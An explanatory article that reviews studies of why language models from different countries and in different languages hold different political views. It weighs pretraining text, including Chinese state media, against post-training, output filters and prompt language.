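# Does training data explain why language models from different countries and in different languages hold different political views?

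## What would it mean for training data to explain a model's worldview?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and the Chinese services DeepSeek and Qwen run on these models, and they give different answers to contested political questions. Models from Chinese companies tend to handle questions about China's government differently from American models, and the same model may describe that government more warmly in Chinese than in English.

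Researchers disagree about the cause. In May 2026, Waight, Yang and colleagues argued in *State media control influences large language models* that governments that control their news media already influence chatbots around the world, because the models learn from text those governments shaped. The same month, Bladon and Bent, in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, attributed national bias to the later training that companies use to turn a raw model into an assistant. Comparing these positions requires knowing how developers build a model and what each side is trying to explain.

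A model's worldview is a pattern of stances and framings that stays stable across many prompts on related subjects, so a single answer cannot establish one. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) had 11 models write about 14 political topics in 16 languages. It found that 88% of the variation in how neutral passages leaned was among responses to differently worded prompts given to the same model, in the same language, on the same topic. Careful studies therefore average over many wordings. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) used 72 versions of the prompt for each of 239 policy statements and sampled 30 answers to each version, or 2,160 answers per statement.

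### How a political stance enters an answer

Training begins with the pretraining corpus, a very large body of text that comes mostly from the web. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to make the token that really came next more probable. For a text of tokens x₁ to x_T, the quantity that training reduces is

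L = − Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}).

This formula does not refer to truth or fairness. If most passages about a country's parliament go on to praise it, praise becomes the likely continuation. Missing text also shapes what a model learns. In their 2026 article *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu point out that decades of censorship have left the Chinese web with little material on subjects such as protests, so a model that learns from it has gaps in its knowledge. This stage produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions.

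Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the base model on example conversations that show the answers they want. In preference optimisation, the training data consists of pairs of answers to the same question, each labelled with the one a person or another model preferred, and training makes the preferred answer more likely than the rejected one. If the people who rate answers dislike criticism of their own government, the model can learn to avoid such criticism. Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones.

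The developer of the American model Olmo 3 publishes the model's training data, which gives an idea of how much text each stage uses. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes pretraining, a shorter midtraining phase, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, in that order. Ceron and colleagues count 4.05 terabytes in the main pretraining set, 180 gigabytes in the midtraining set, 3 gigabytes for fine-tuning and 810 megabytes for preference pairs. The pretraining text is more than a thousand times larger than the fine-tuning text. Size alone does not determine which has more influence, because the small sets are used last and directly train how the model answers questions.

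A model's answers can still change after its weights are fixed. An operator can place a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's message. Waight and colleagues note that xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, acknowledged that a change to Grok's response software had steered it towards one political topic. A service can also use retrieval, fetching documents when the user asks a question and adding them to the prompt, so the answer reflects what the search returned.

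Finally, a separate program may inspect the finished answer and remove it. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) recorded the traffic between their browser and five Chinese chat services. When they asked Qwen "Who is the leader of China?", the server sent an answer naming Xi Jinping, but a content warning then replaced it on the screen. An auditor who recorded only the screen would wrongly attribute the missing answer to the model's training.

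Fine-tuning conversations and preference pairs are training data too, and supervised fine-tuning uses the same next-token formula as pretraining. China's national standard for chatbots and similar services, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), defines training data as all data that serve directly as input for model training, which covers both pretraining and fine-tuning. On that definition, the claim that training data explains a model's politics is almost trivially true, since only prompts, retrieved documents and filters fall outside it. The dispute is mainly about how much of a model's politics comes from pretraining text and how much from deliberate shaping afterwards.

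Even this division is imprecise. Bladon and Bent contrast "humans" with "data" in their title, but the post-training they hold responsible works largely through examples and ratings, which are also data. They also say they cannot tell a deliberate national objective from a side effect of training a model to be helpful or harmless. Pretraining text, in turn, reflects deliberate choices. Developers filter it, and some of it is news that a government scripted, although the company that later collected the page may have had no political aim.

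### Refusal, valence and framing

Studies of political bias often measure different things under the same name, including refusal, valence and framing. A refusal is a reply that declines to answer. Pan and Xu detected refusals by searching short replies for phrases such as "sorry" and "I am unable". Valence is how favourable an answer is to a named government, leader or position. Waight and colleagues measured it by showing raters two unlabelled answers to the same question and asking which was more favourable to the Chinese government. Framing is which causes, actors and considerations an answer puts forward or leaves out. When Pan and Xu asked about internet censorship in China, one Chinese model left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, and wrote that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law". The model did not refuse to answer, but a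 reader would learn very little about censorship from its reply.

A high refusal rate suggests post-training or a filter, because ordinary web pages seldom apologise for being unable to discuss a subject. This evidence is not conclusive, since Pan and Xu's list of refusal phrases includes "I do not know", which a model might also produce when its corpus contained nothing about the subject. A favourable valence or a selective framing could come from any of the stages.

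The choice of outcome can even reverse a study's conclusion. Pan and Xu found that refusals differed more between Chinese and non-Chinese models than between languages. Amayuelas and colleagues found that language mattered more. They had each model write a case for a position, a case against it and a neutral passage, then measured where the neutral passage fell between the two cases. Prompt language and its interactions accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in where it fell, against 12% for everything to do with the choice of model. The results are compatible because the first study measured whether a model will talk about Chinese politics, and the second measured where it places the middle on topics such as gender and immigration.

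Refusals can also distort a measurement of valence. If a model declines the most sensitive questions, its average valence reflects only its answers to the rest. Amayuelas and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis without the combinations of language and topic that any model had refused, and language still mattered more.

### Presence, effect and share

"Training data explains the difference" can stand for claims of very different strength.

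The weakest claim is that certain political text is in the corpus. If the corpus is open, a search can settle this. Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text in many languages, for documents that share long runs of words with Chinese state-coordinated media, meaning news that the government scripted or curated. Commercial developers keep their corpora secret, so the team gave their models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases and checked whether the models completed them. A correct completion is good evidence that the phrase was in the training data, but no evidence that it changed the model's opinions.

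A stronger, causal claim is that adding or removing the text changes the model's answers. Testing this requires an experiment that varies the text and keeps everything else the same, such as the one by Waight and colleagues, who further trained an existing open model on scripted news. The experiment also needs comparison texts in the same language, because training on any large amount of Chinese text might shift a model's answers about China. Correlations can't establish the causal claim. Ceron and colleagues found that the stances in a corpus and those of the model trained on it tend to align across policy issues, but they caution that this does not show that changing the data would change the model to match.

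The strongest claim is that pretraining text accounts for most of the gap in political views between real models. An effect can be real and still explain only a small part of that gap. To establish the share, researchers would have to know how the same commercial systems would answer if they had learned from different text. Waight and colleagues concede that none of their experiments fully reproduces that situation. They argue that media control is the explanation that best fits their six studies taken together. This is a reasonable case for an effect on commercial models, but it doesn't show how much of the gap the effect explains.

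Comparing a base model with its finished version may help show whether a political leaning came from pretraining or post-training. Bladon and Bent did this for seven families of models and found, for example, that Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China before post-training and strongly favourable after it. This is evidence against the simple explanation that Chinese text produces pro-China answers on its own. However, they acknowledge that post-training might, in some models, bring out a leaning that the base model already had and that their multiple-choice test failed to detect.

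### Why origin and language do not isolate the corpus

Much of the evidence comes from audits, in which researchers ask finished models the same questions. Researchers can vary the prompt language and the model's origin, meaning the country where its developer is based and regulated, but neither comparison isolates the effect of the training data.

Models from different countries can differ in several connected ways at once, as China's standard, in force since 1 November 2025, shows. Developers must not collect from any source in which more than 5% of sampled content is "illegal and unhealthy", a category that includes harming the national image, and they must filter what they collect. The people who label training examples must be taught the relevant laws and pass an assessment. Developers must also screen what users type and make safety a main criterion in training, for which the standard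 suggests fine-tuning on safety examples. The recommended tests include at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should not, and the second set covers China's political system, beliefs and history. These rules can therefore affect what a model says about China as well as whether it replies. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Georgetown University group that published the English translation, doubts how enforceable the stricter provisions are. Even with loose enforcement, an auditor who switches from an American model to a Chinese one changes the corpus, the annotators and the law together. The market changes too, since the two companies may be trying to please different customers.

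Changing the prompt language seems to give a cleaner comparison, because the model and its owner stay the same. Waight and colleagues rely on a model's tendency to draw more heavily on training text in the language of the question. But the language is also a clue about the person asking. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) gave ChatGPT remarks from people with various political outlooks, without naming those outlooks, and ChatGPT's later answers aligned with the views the remarks implied. A question in Chinese might similarly hint at the asker's views.

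It is unclear how strong that hint is. *Poli-Bias* (2026) found a weak and inconsistent effect when it stated the user's nationality outright. Depending on the model, 12% to 33% of paired answers about international conflicts moved towards the user's country, while 7% to 23% moved away from it. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) separates the two influences by varying the user's biography across 2,700 invented profiles and asking every question in English. Filters add another complication. Ablove and colleagues found that the chatbots Qwen, DeepSeek and ByteDance's Doubao each blocked a largely different set of questions in English than in Chinese before the model generated any text.

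Suppose researchers audit a Chinese model and an American model by asking both the same questions about the Chinese government, in Chinese and in English, and counting the pro-government answers.

| Invented figures | Asked in Chinese | Asked in English | Language gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese model | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| American model | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| Origin gap | 40 points | 50 points | |

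The language gaps average 15 points and the origin gaps 45. The table doesn't show that the corpus caused the language gaps, even though only the language changed, or that company policy and law caused the origin gaps. The same results could occur if the causes were reversed.

An auditor would see the same four percentages under either of two training histories. In the first, pretraining text fully accounts for the gap between companies and the gap between languages. The Chinese company's corpus contains more pro-government text than the American company's in both languages, each corpus contains more of it in Chinese than in English, and post-training changes nothing. In the second, pretraining text contributes nothing to either gap. Both companies use the same corpus, which by itself would lead to a score of 20% in either language. The Chinese company's post-training adds 50 points. A question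 in Chinese then leads both models to adapt to a presumed Chinese reader, which adds 20 points for the American model and 10 for the Chinese one, whose score has less room to rise.

To tell these histories apart, someone would have to swap the corpora. Suppose the Chinese company retrained its model on the American corpus, changed nothing else, and saw its English figure fall from 70% to 45%. The corpus would then account for 25 of the 50 points between the two models in English. If the American company retrained its model on the Chinese corpus, its figure might rise only from 20% to 30%, a contribution of 10 points. Both results could be correct, because a corpus's influence may depend on the post-training that follows. In that case, the corpus's share of the gap has no single value. Outsiders cannot make such a swap with commercial models. Waight and colleagues say they experimented on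 a small open model instead because training procedures are undisclosed and training many models from scratch is prohibitively expensive.

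## How do answers differ between models built in different countries?

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 public figures and measured how favourable each description was. Their paper, *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, is one of the most thorough comparisons of models by origin. Six of the models came from the United States, four from China, three from Russia, two from France, and one each from Germany, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The team avoided opinion questionnaires because small changes in wording can change a model's answers, and because people seldom use chatbots that way.

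The names came from Pantheon, a database of famous people drawn from Wikipedia. Each person was born after 1850, was still alive or had died after 1920, and had a Wikipedia summary in all six official languages of the United Nations (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish). More than half were politicians or military figures. The team queried each model in whichever of the six languages it supported. They did this in November and December 2024, so the results describe models that are now two years old.

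### From a description to a score

The researchers first prompted a model with "Tell me about" followed by a person's name, such as Edward Snowden. They then opened a new conversation with the same model, presented the description as written by "someone", and asked what the writer probably thought of the person. The model had to choose one of five labels from "very negative" to "very positive", which the researchers converted to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Starting a new conversation greatly reduced refusals.

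The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to compare every description with the person's Wikipedia summary, and discarded the 14% that did not match or were refusals. After two smaller rounds of cleaning, they had 257,417 ratings from 77 combinations of model and language.

To find out which values separated the models, the team used a list of 61 tags adapted from the Manifesto Project, which codes the programmes of political parties. GPT-4 assigned tags to each person based on their English Wikipedia summary. Snowden, for example, received tags for freedom and human rights and for a negative view of the United States. Averaging a model's scores for everyone with a given tag shows how favourably it describes people who hold that position.

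The method has weaknesses that affect comparisons between countries. Each model graded its own text, so a low score could come from a hostile description or from a harsh reading of a neutral one. The researchers considered using a single grader for all the models but expected its political bias to affect the scores. They checked some of the tags by hand but not systematically, and they acknowledge that tagging from English summaries may impose a Western view of, for example, who counts as corrupt.

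Models also use the scale differently. Answers in Arabic and Chinese were more positive about people in general than answers in the other languages. When comparing two groups of models on a tag, the team therefore used Welch's t-test to check whether the gap between the groups was different for people with the tag than for people without it. This comparison corrects for a group's tendency to rate everyone more positively. For individual people, the team used the Mann–Whitney U test, which tests whether one group's scores tend to rank above the other's. It does not correct for that tendency, so the team looked only at the people with the most extreme gaps.

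### Which values separate the groups

Western models were relatively favourable to people tagged with peace, equality, minority groups, and freedom and human rights. The models from Arabic countries differed most from the rest. They gave people with those tags relatively low scores and rated people associated with centralised power more favourably. Russian models were relatively favourable to people tagged with nationalisation and Marxism. The Chinese models stood out mainly for giving low scores to critics of China.

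The answers showed a similar pattern when sorted by prompt language. English, French and Spanish answers resembled one another and favoured human rights, equality and environmentalism. Russian answers favoured state control of the economy and were more critical of the West, and Chinese answers gave low scores to China's critics. The researchers also used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data points vary most. A single axis, running from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, accounted for 54.7% of the variation among the 77 combinations. The Western languages lay towards one end and the other three languages towards the opposite end. A second axis, with criticism of China at one end, accounted for 11.3%.

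These percentages show the pattern of disagreement between the models but not its size. The charts of regions and languages show each group's distance from the average of all groups, so they only show which groups are relatively warm towards whom. Tijl De Bie, a member of the team, told Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, that the effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation" but could matter because so many people will use the models.

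The gaps are easiest to see in how models judge individual people. Buyl and colleagues compared American models answering in English with Chinese models answering in Chinese and listed the 20 people with the largest gaps in each direction. Those the American models favoured were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while those the Chinese models favoured were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. These lists show only the extremes among almost 4,000 people, and the comparison changes both the models' country of origin and the language they answer in.

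The regional averages have a milder form of the same problem, because they cover only the languages each model supports. The two models from Arabic countries answered only in Arabic and English, while Claude, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini answered in all six languages. Part of the gap between Arabic and Western models could therefore come from differences between answers in Arabic and answers in French or Spanish.

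Models from the same country also disagreed. Among American models answering in English, Gemini was more favourable to people associated with inclusion and sustainability, and Grok to people associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Among Chinese models answering in Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan took opposite sides on whether to support the United States and Europe or China and Russia. Buyl and colleagues suggest that this is because Baidu builds for the domestic market while Alibaba wants Qwen to do well on international rankings. If so, knowing that a model is Chinese is not enough to predict its answers.

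### Do models favour their own country?

Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025), in *Do language models favor their home countries?*, asked four models to rate six world leaders on the domestic economy, international relations, human rights and the environment, using a scale from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). Over three days in March 2025, they collected 5,000 sets of answers from GPT-4o, 1,200 from DeepSeek, 3,000 from Grok and 10,000 from the French model Mistral. The models also rated the United Nations and six places, including China, Taiwan and the United States.

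All four models rated Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelenskyy positively, and Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump negatively. They also rated Xi Jinping negatively, except for DeepSeek, which was favourable to him. These results contradict the simple prediction that each model would prefer its own side. Mistral did not rate Macron higher than the other models did, and Grok gave Zelenskyy very high marks at a time when Elon Musk, who runs the company behind Grok, was publicly attacking Zelenskyy.

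DeepSeek rated Xi and Putin significantly higher than the other three models did, and its ratings of Xi and China rose further when the questions were in Chinese. But it did not rate Xi especially highly compared with other leaders. It consistently rated Macron above him, and it rated Xi slightly below neutral on human rights. Of all the places on the list, it rated Taiwan and Japan highest. DeepSeek seems to have broadly Western preferences, but a more favourable view of the Chinese and Russian governments than the other models have.

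The comparison includes only one model from China and one from France, so the large samples are weaker evidence of differences between countries than they appear. Thousands of answers from one model measure that model precisely and make even small differences statistically significant, but they provide little information about other models from the same country.

Chang and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether favourability towards a leader affects beliefs about facts. They told DeepSeek and GPT-4o how favourably to regard a leader, then asked how far they agreed with false statements. The higher the assigned rating, the more both models agreed with flattering falsehoods, such as a story that Putin had knelt before Xi. The link was weaker for hostile falsehoods, especially in GPT-4o. Because the prompts assigned the attitudes, the experiment does not show that DeepSeek's own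 higher opinion of Xi makes it more likely to agree with falsehoods about him.

### Longer answers on contested subjects

*The World According to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ülgen, 2025), published by the think tank Carnegie Europe, compared models' arguments rather than numerical ratings. It gave five models ten prompts about international relations and told them to take a firm position. The table shows their positions on six of the subjects, with Qwen answering in English.

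| Position | ChatGPT (US) | Llama (US) | Mistral (France) | Qwen (China) | Doubao (China) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's concerns about NATO enlargement are valid | Yes | Yes | To some extent | Not entirely | Yes |
| NATO's intervention in Kosovo was compatible with international law | Not fully | No | Yes | Not fully | No |
| Exports of advanced AI chips to China should be curtailed | Yes | Yes | Yes | With caution, no blanket limit | No |
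| The US should go to war if necessary to protect Taiwan | No | No | Yes | As a last resort | No |
| Hamas is a terrorist entity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Takes no side | No |
| Democracy and human rights should be universal values | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, adapted to national conditions |

Only the questions about chips and Hamas divided the models roughly by origin. On Kosovo, Meta's Llama gave the same answer as Doubao, while Mistral gave a different one. On Taiwan, ChatGPT and Doubao reached the same conclusion, but Doubao's reason was that the island is "an integral part of China's territory". Counting only yes and no answers would miss this difference in framing.

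Ülgen judged Doubao the clear outlier and found Qwen's English answers closest to ChatGPT's, although Qwen moved towards Beijing's positions on several subjects when he asked in Chinese. He used only ten prompts and judged the answers himself, so his results cannot show how common these patterns are. They do confirm that two large Chinese companies can release models with quite different politics, which Buyl and colleagues had found with Qwen and Wenxiaoyan using different questions.

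The Media and Journalism Research Center had many more people judge the answers. Its study, *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics* (Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues, 2026), tested the free versions of eight chatbots on 30 subjects in 15 countries, including caste in India, elections in Egypt and the dictatorship in Argentina. Specialists wrote a short reference text on each subject. A separate group of experts then asked the chatbots neutral questions in English and local languages, and scored the replies from 1 to 5 for neutrality, factual accuracy, balance and tone.

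The chatbots' scores did not follow their country of origin. Grok had the highest overall average, 4.59, followed by Gemini at 4.35. DeepSeek, the only one from outside the United States, averaged 3.78, which placed it between Grok and the lowest-scoring American chatbot, Meta AI, at 3.63.

All eight chatbots had similar strengths and weaknesses. They did well on subjects with ample, accessible documentation, such as Britain's National Health Service or the persecution of gay people in Egypt. They were vaguer about West Papua, where they tended to mention "long-standing tensions" and leave out much of the local reporting on abuses by security forces. Dragomir and colleagues attribute this pattern to differences in how well the training data covers each subject. That is plausible, but the chatbots' search tools would also favour the well-documented subjects.

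The study is limited evidence about how a model's country of origin affects its answers. A low balance score does not show which side the answer favoured. The 15 countries also did not include China or the United States, so the experts tested DeepSeek only on subjects where a Chinese developer has comparatively little reason to steer the answer.

### Where origin makes little difference

Chinese and American models give very similar answers to moral questions. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used two surveys to compare ten models from each country with thousands of Chinese and American people. One survey measures moral priorities such as care, loyalty and respect for authority. The other consists of 19 questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, about whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism can ever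 be justified.

The researchers adjusted the answers for any general tendency to give high or low ratings, then calculated the cosine similarity between each model and each person, which is 1 when two patterns of answers match exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated. All 20 models were closer to the Americans than to the Chinese people on both surveys. On the World Values Survey questions, similarity to Americans exceeded similarity to Chinese people by about 0.30. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones, and on the other survey a model's origin made no detectable difference to the gap. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, reduced the gap only slightly.

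On the moral priorities survey, even the average Chinese answer was slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people, presumably because opinion within China varies so much. This could have undermined the finding above, so the researchers compared each model with that average, and every model leaned further towards the Americans than the average did. They also had to drop two Chinese and three American models from the main World Values Survey comparison because those models always refused to answer some of its questions.

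Other studies have found similar results. Han and Liu put 260 World Values Survey questions to GPT, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and found that answers clustered by language more than by model. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) tested ten frontier models for gender bias. On a scale where positive numbers mean favouring men or following a stereotype, American models averaged +0.03 and Chinese models +0.02. The two groups counted as equivalent if differences of up to 0.1 were considered negligible, but not if the limit was 0.08.

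Liu and colleagues had reported the opposite in 2024, finding individualist values in two American models and collectivist values in two Chinese ones. Haslett and colleagues point out that Liu's team compared the models with a single sample of 30 Chinese students and treated those students as stand-ins for Westerners.

The evidence partly supports some observers' suggestion that Chinese models are socially liberal wherever the Chinese government has no official line. According to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Peng and colleagues tested 43 models from the United States, Europe, China and the Middle East and found that most leaned left or centre-left. Buyl and colleagues found Qwen more favourable than other Chinese models to people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups. But Haslett and colleagues measured closeness to Americans, who are divided on abortion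 and euthanasia, and did not choose their questions according to whether Beijing had a position. A proper test would have to sort the questions that way in advance.

### Does shared web text explain the agreement?

The obvious explanation for the agreement is that developers everywhere train their models on much the same web text. Chang and colleagues cite DeepSeek's account of an early model, which the company trained on two trillion tokens of English and Chinese text after removing duplicates from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They put the English share of the input documents at 46% and the Chinese share at less than 6%. A model trained on that mix could easily absorb American assumptions about divorce or individual rights, whatever its developer intended.

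Post-training could produce the same agreement. If a Chinese company fine-tuned its model on answers written by ChatGPT, or tuned it to score well on American benchmarks, its values would move towards American ones even if its pretraining corpus were entirely Chinese.

Text that all the companies share also can't explain why their models disagree, so the differences must come from something else, such as additional Chinese text, different filtering or different post-training. If ordinary Chinese web text were responsible, Chinese models should resemble Chinese public opinion on many subjects, including the death penalty, which Chinese respondents considered highly justifiable. Haslett and colleagues found very little movement toward Chinese public opinion. A gap concentrated on China's leaders and critics looks more like the result of deliberate post-training.

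This is also what we would expect if state-coordinated media were the important part of the corpus, as Waight and colleagues argue. Scripted news is largely about leaders and policy, so a model could learn its view of Xi from that news and its view of divorce from other text. Some evidence suggests that the differences extend beyond politics. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found terms associated with the Chinese government in DeepSeek's answers about culture and lifestyle. A developer would have little reason to plant official vocabulary there, so this looks more like an effect of the training text.

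### Why audits cannot settle the cause

Several of these researchers use training data to explain their results, but none tested this by varying the data. Ülgen thinks Qwen probably drew on its English corpus for English prompts and its Chinese corpus for Chinese ones. Because DeepSeek gave Xi low marks on human rights, Chang and colleagues infer that Western media coverage may have dominated its training. Buyl and colleagues suggest that a model such as YandexGPT, which supports only Russian and English, may reflect Russian texts more strongly because they make up more of its corpus. Each explanation is reasonable, but post-training could have produced the same answers.

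Researchers also cannot settle the matter by asking the model. Chang and colleagues examined the reasoning that DeepSeek generates before it answers and found a passage about Xi that mentioned "avoiding commentary on domestic policies". They took this as direct evidence of a guardrail, a rule imposed by the developer. Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026) describes a similar result from the China Media Project, whose researchers got Qwen3 to state that it had to "follow specific guidelines" when discussing China's reputation. Such passages may reflect real instructions or fine-tuning, but a language model can also write a plausible account of rules nobody gave it, especially if its training data contains many articles about Chinese censorship.

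Buyl and colleagues conclude that differences between corpora in different languages cannot fully explain the differences in models' answers, because the answers vary with a model's origin as well as the prompt language. They attribute the remaining differences to developers' design choices. These may include the criteria for selecting training text as well as later training, so the corpus remains a possible cause. They did not try to identify the cause, because most of the companies disclose too little about how they built their models.

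## Whose political text is in the training data?

Researchers who look for political text in pretraining data have to search open collections, many of which come from Common Crawl, an archive that held text from more than 250 billion web pages by early 2024. Commercial developers also use Common Crawl, but each filters it differently and adds other material, so an open collection is only a rough guide to what a commercial corpus contains.

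Researchers have measured government text in these collections both by searching all the documents for wording that overlaps with official news and by counting pages from state media websites. The two methods give very different totals for Chinese text.

### Official wording on Chinese web pages

In the first of their six studies, Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, about 189 million documents, for state-coordinated media. They started with 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to central government scripts. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine and carries approved content. Removing duplicates left about 622,000 articles.

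To compare a web page with an article, the team split both into overlapping sequences of five words and calculated the cosine similarity of the counts:

similarity(A, B) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the number of times sequence i occurs in each text. The team counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. If the page and the article each contain 100 different sequences, once each, they must share 20 to reach that score. If the page contains 400 and the article still contains 100, they must share 40. The team chose this low threshold because a web page usually includes menus, advertisements and other articles as well as the copied passage.

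Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs by hand. Of the pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one judged that 86% involved copying, either from each other or from a shared source, and the other judged that 95% did. Most matching pages shared passages with an official article but were not reprints of it, and many had no single subject because they combined several items.

The search found 3.1 million matching documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese collection. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, such as Xi, Mao Zedong or the National People's Congress, the rate was between 3% and 24%, depending on the term. Documents about football and the weather stayed close to the overall rate. The higher rates matter more for political bias, because a model learns what to write about Xi largely from pages that mention him.

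But a matching page may not praise the government. A critical article that quotes a long passage from an official speech could match, and any page about a party congress is likely to repeat some of its official vocabulary.

The result also depends on how broadly researchers define state text. When the team compared CulturaX with 7.2 million articles from Xinhua, the state news agency, and transcripts of the main evening television news, match rates rose for every kind of page. Even pages about football and the weather matched more often, because Xinhua publishes a lot of ordinary news.

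Waight and colleagues note that the 1.64% is about 41 times the share of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. The comparison is uneven because it counts copies of official text across the web but only Wikipedia's own pages. When the team searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, they found it in 0.13% of the collection, which reduces the ratio to about 12.

The team searched the web addresses of the matching pages and found that only 12.2% were on Chinese government domains or any of 3,383 news websites from mainland China. The ten sites with the most matches included Xinhua and a site owned by the Communist Party's Beijing committee, but also the websites of a biotechnology company and a machine manufacturer.

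The team suggest that this wording reaches the corpus in two ways. Common Crawl collects pages from newspapers that must print government scripts, and standard official phrases also spread across the Chinese internet without anyone ordering a particular site to use them. They think the second is probably more common. A developer who blocked every site on their list would remove only about an eighth of the matching pages and would lose 7.64% of all the Chinese documents. The list is incomplete, so the true share of matching pages from official and news sites is probably somewhat higher.

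### What commercial models have memorised

In their second study, the phrase-completion test on commercial models, Waight and colleagues used lasso regression, which selects the most informative predictors, to find 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished state-coordinated media from other Chinese web text. For comparison, they also selected 1,000 phrases typical of the other text. They gave each model the first half of a phrase, took its most probable continuation, and counted the characters they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn it into the real ending. They considered a phrase memorised if this count was less than 40% of the length of the completion or the real ending, whichever was longer.

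The five models, three from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated phrases, which was at least as high as the rates for the comparison phrases. These rates don't measure how much state media the corpora contain, because models can reproduce only a small part of their training text and the team chose phrases that were common enough to be memorised.

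Many of the phrases were political slogans. One memorised example is an instruction to follow Xi Jinping Thought, strengthen the "Four Consciousnesses" and achieve the "Two Upholds". The comparison phrases included website boilerplate, such as a notice that republishing an article does not imply endorsement. Both kinds of phrase appear on so many pages that a model could learn an official slogan without being trained on any of the news articles in the team's collection. The researchers therefore also tested randomly chosen three-sentence passages from scripted articles that many newspapers had printed. Models could reproduce some of these passages too, which is stronger evidence that the articles themselves were in the training data.

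The 40% limit is also lenient. In one example that counted as memorised, the model completed the official name of Xi's doctrine and then continued with different words. A model could do that just by knowing the name. The team checked whether state-coordinated phrases were easier to predict and estimated that they were less predictable than the comparison phrases. Two assistants also reviewed a sample of completions and found that the measure became much less reliable above the 40% limit.

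The researchers later repeated the test on ten newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Their web page *Memorization Evidence* reports that newer and larger models memorised more and completed state-coordinated phrases more often than general web text.

Part of the increase may come from changes to the test. The team used a system prompt to tell the newer models to continue the text without commentary, and let them write up to four times as much. They also accepted a match anywhere in the completion instead of only at the beginning. They applied this looser rule to the older models too, but the newer models' longer completions offer more places to find a match. Larger models also tend to memorise more of their training data, so a higher rate does not mean that developers have added more state media to it. The comparison between the two kinds of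 phrase is more useful, because each model completed both under the same conditions.

### State media in 114 languages

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) report the largest count by website. They extracted 118 million state media articles in 114 languages from two open collections, FineWeb for English and FineWeb-2 for other languages. They also used the resulting dataset, WorldStateMedia, to test how chatbots respond when retrieving such articles.

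The team took their list of outlets from State Media Monitor, a database that assesses the funding, ownership and editorial control of public and state media. They grouped its seven categories into controlled outlets, such as Russia's RT, and independent ones, such as the BBC. They used a language model to suggest web addresses for the outlets, then checked the addresses by hand.

The 118 million articles include repeated copies. FineWeb removes duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, so an article that stays online for years can appear many times. Counting each web address once leaves 58 million articles. Li and colleagues kept the larger number because developers who train on these collections also train on the copies.

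State media make up the largest share of the web text in languages that have few pages overall.

| Language | Pages in FineWeb-2 | Share from state media | Controlled outlets' share of state media pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 238,000 | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.2 million | 7.7% | 0% |
| Hausa | 570,000 | 7.0% | 2.7% |
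| Arabic | 62 million | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Turkish | 95 million | 3.4% | 91.4% |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 74.8% |

A high share of state media pages does not always mean a lot of government propaganda. Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, has almost the same share as Belarusian, but its state media pages all come from independent public broadcasters. Where controlled outlets account for a low or moderate percentage of the state media pages, the remaining pages are not always from independent outlets, because some outlets have no label. For example, none of the Uyghur pages is labeled independent.

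The table also does not show which government is responsible. The Uyghur figure may include articles from both Chinese state media and Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster that has published in Uyghur and often criticizes China.

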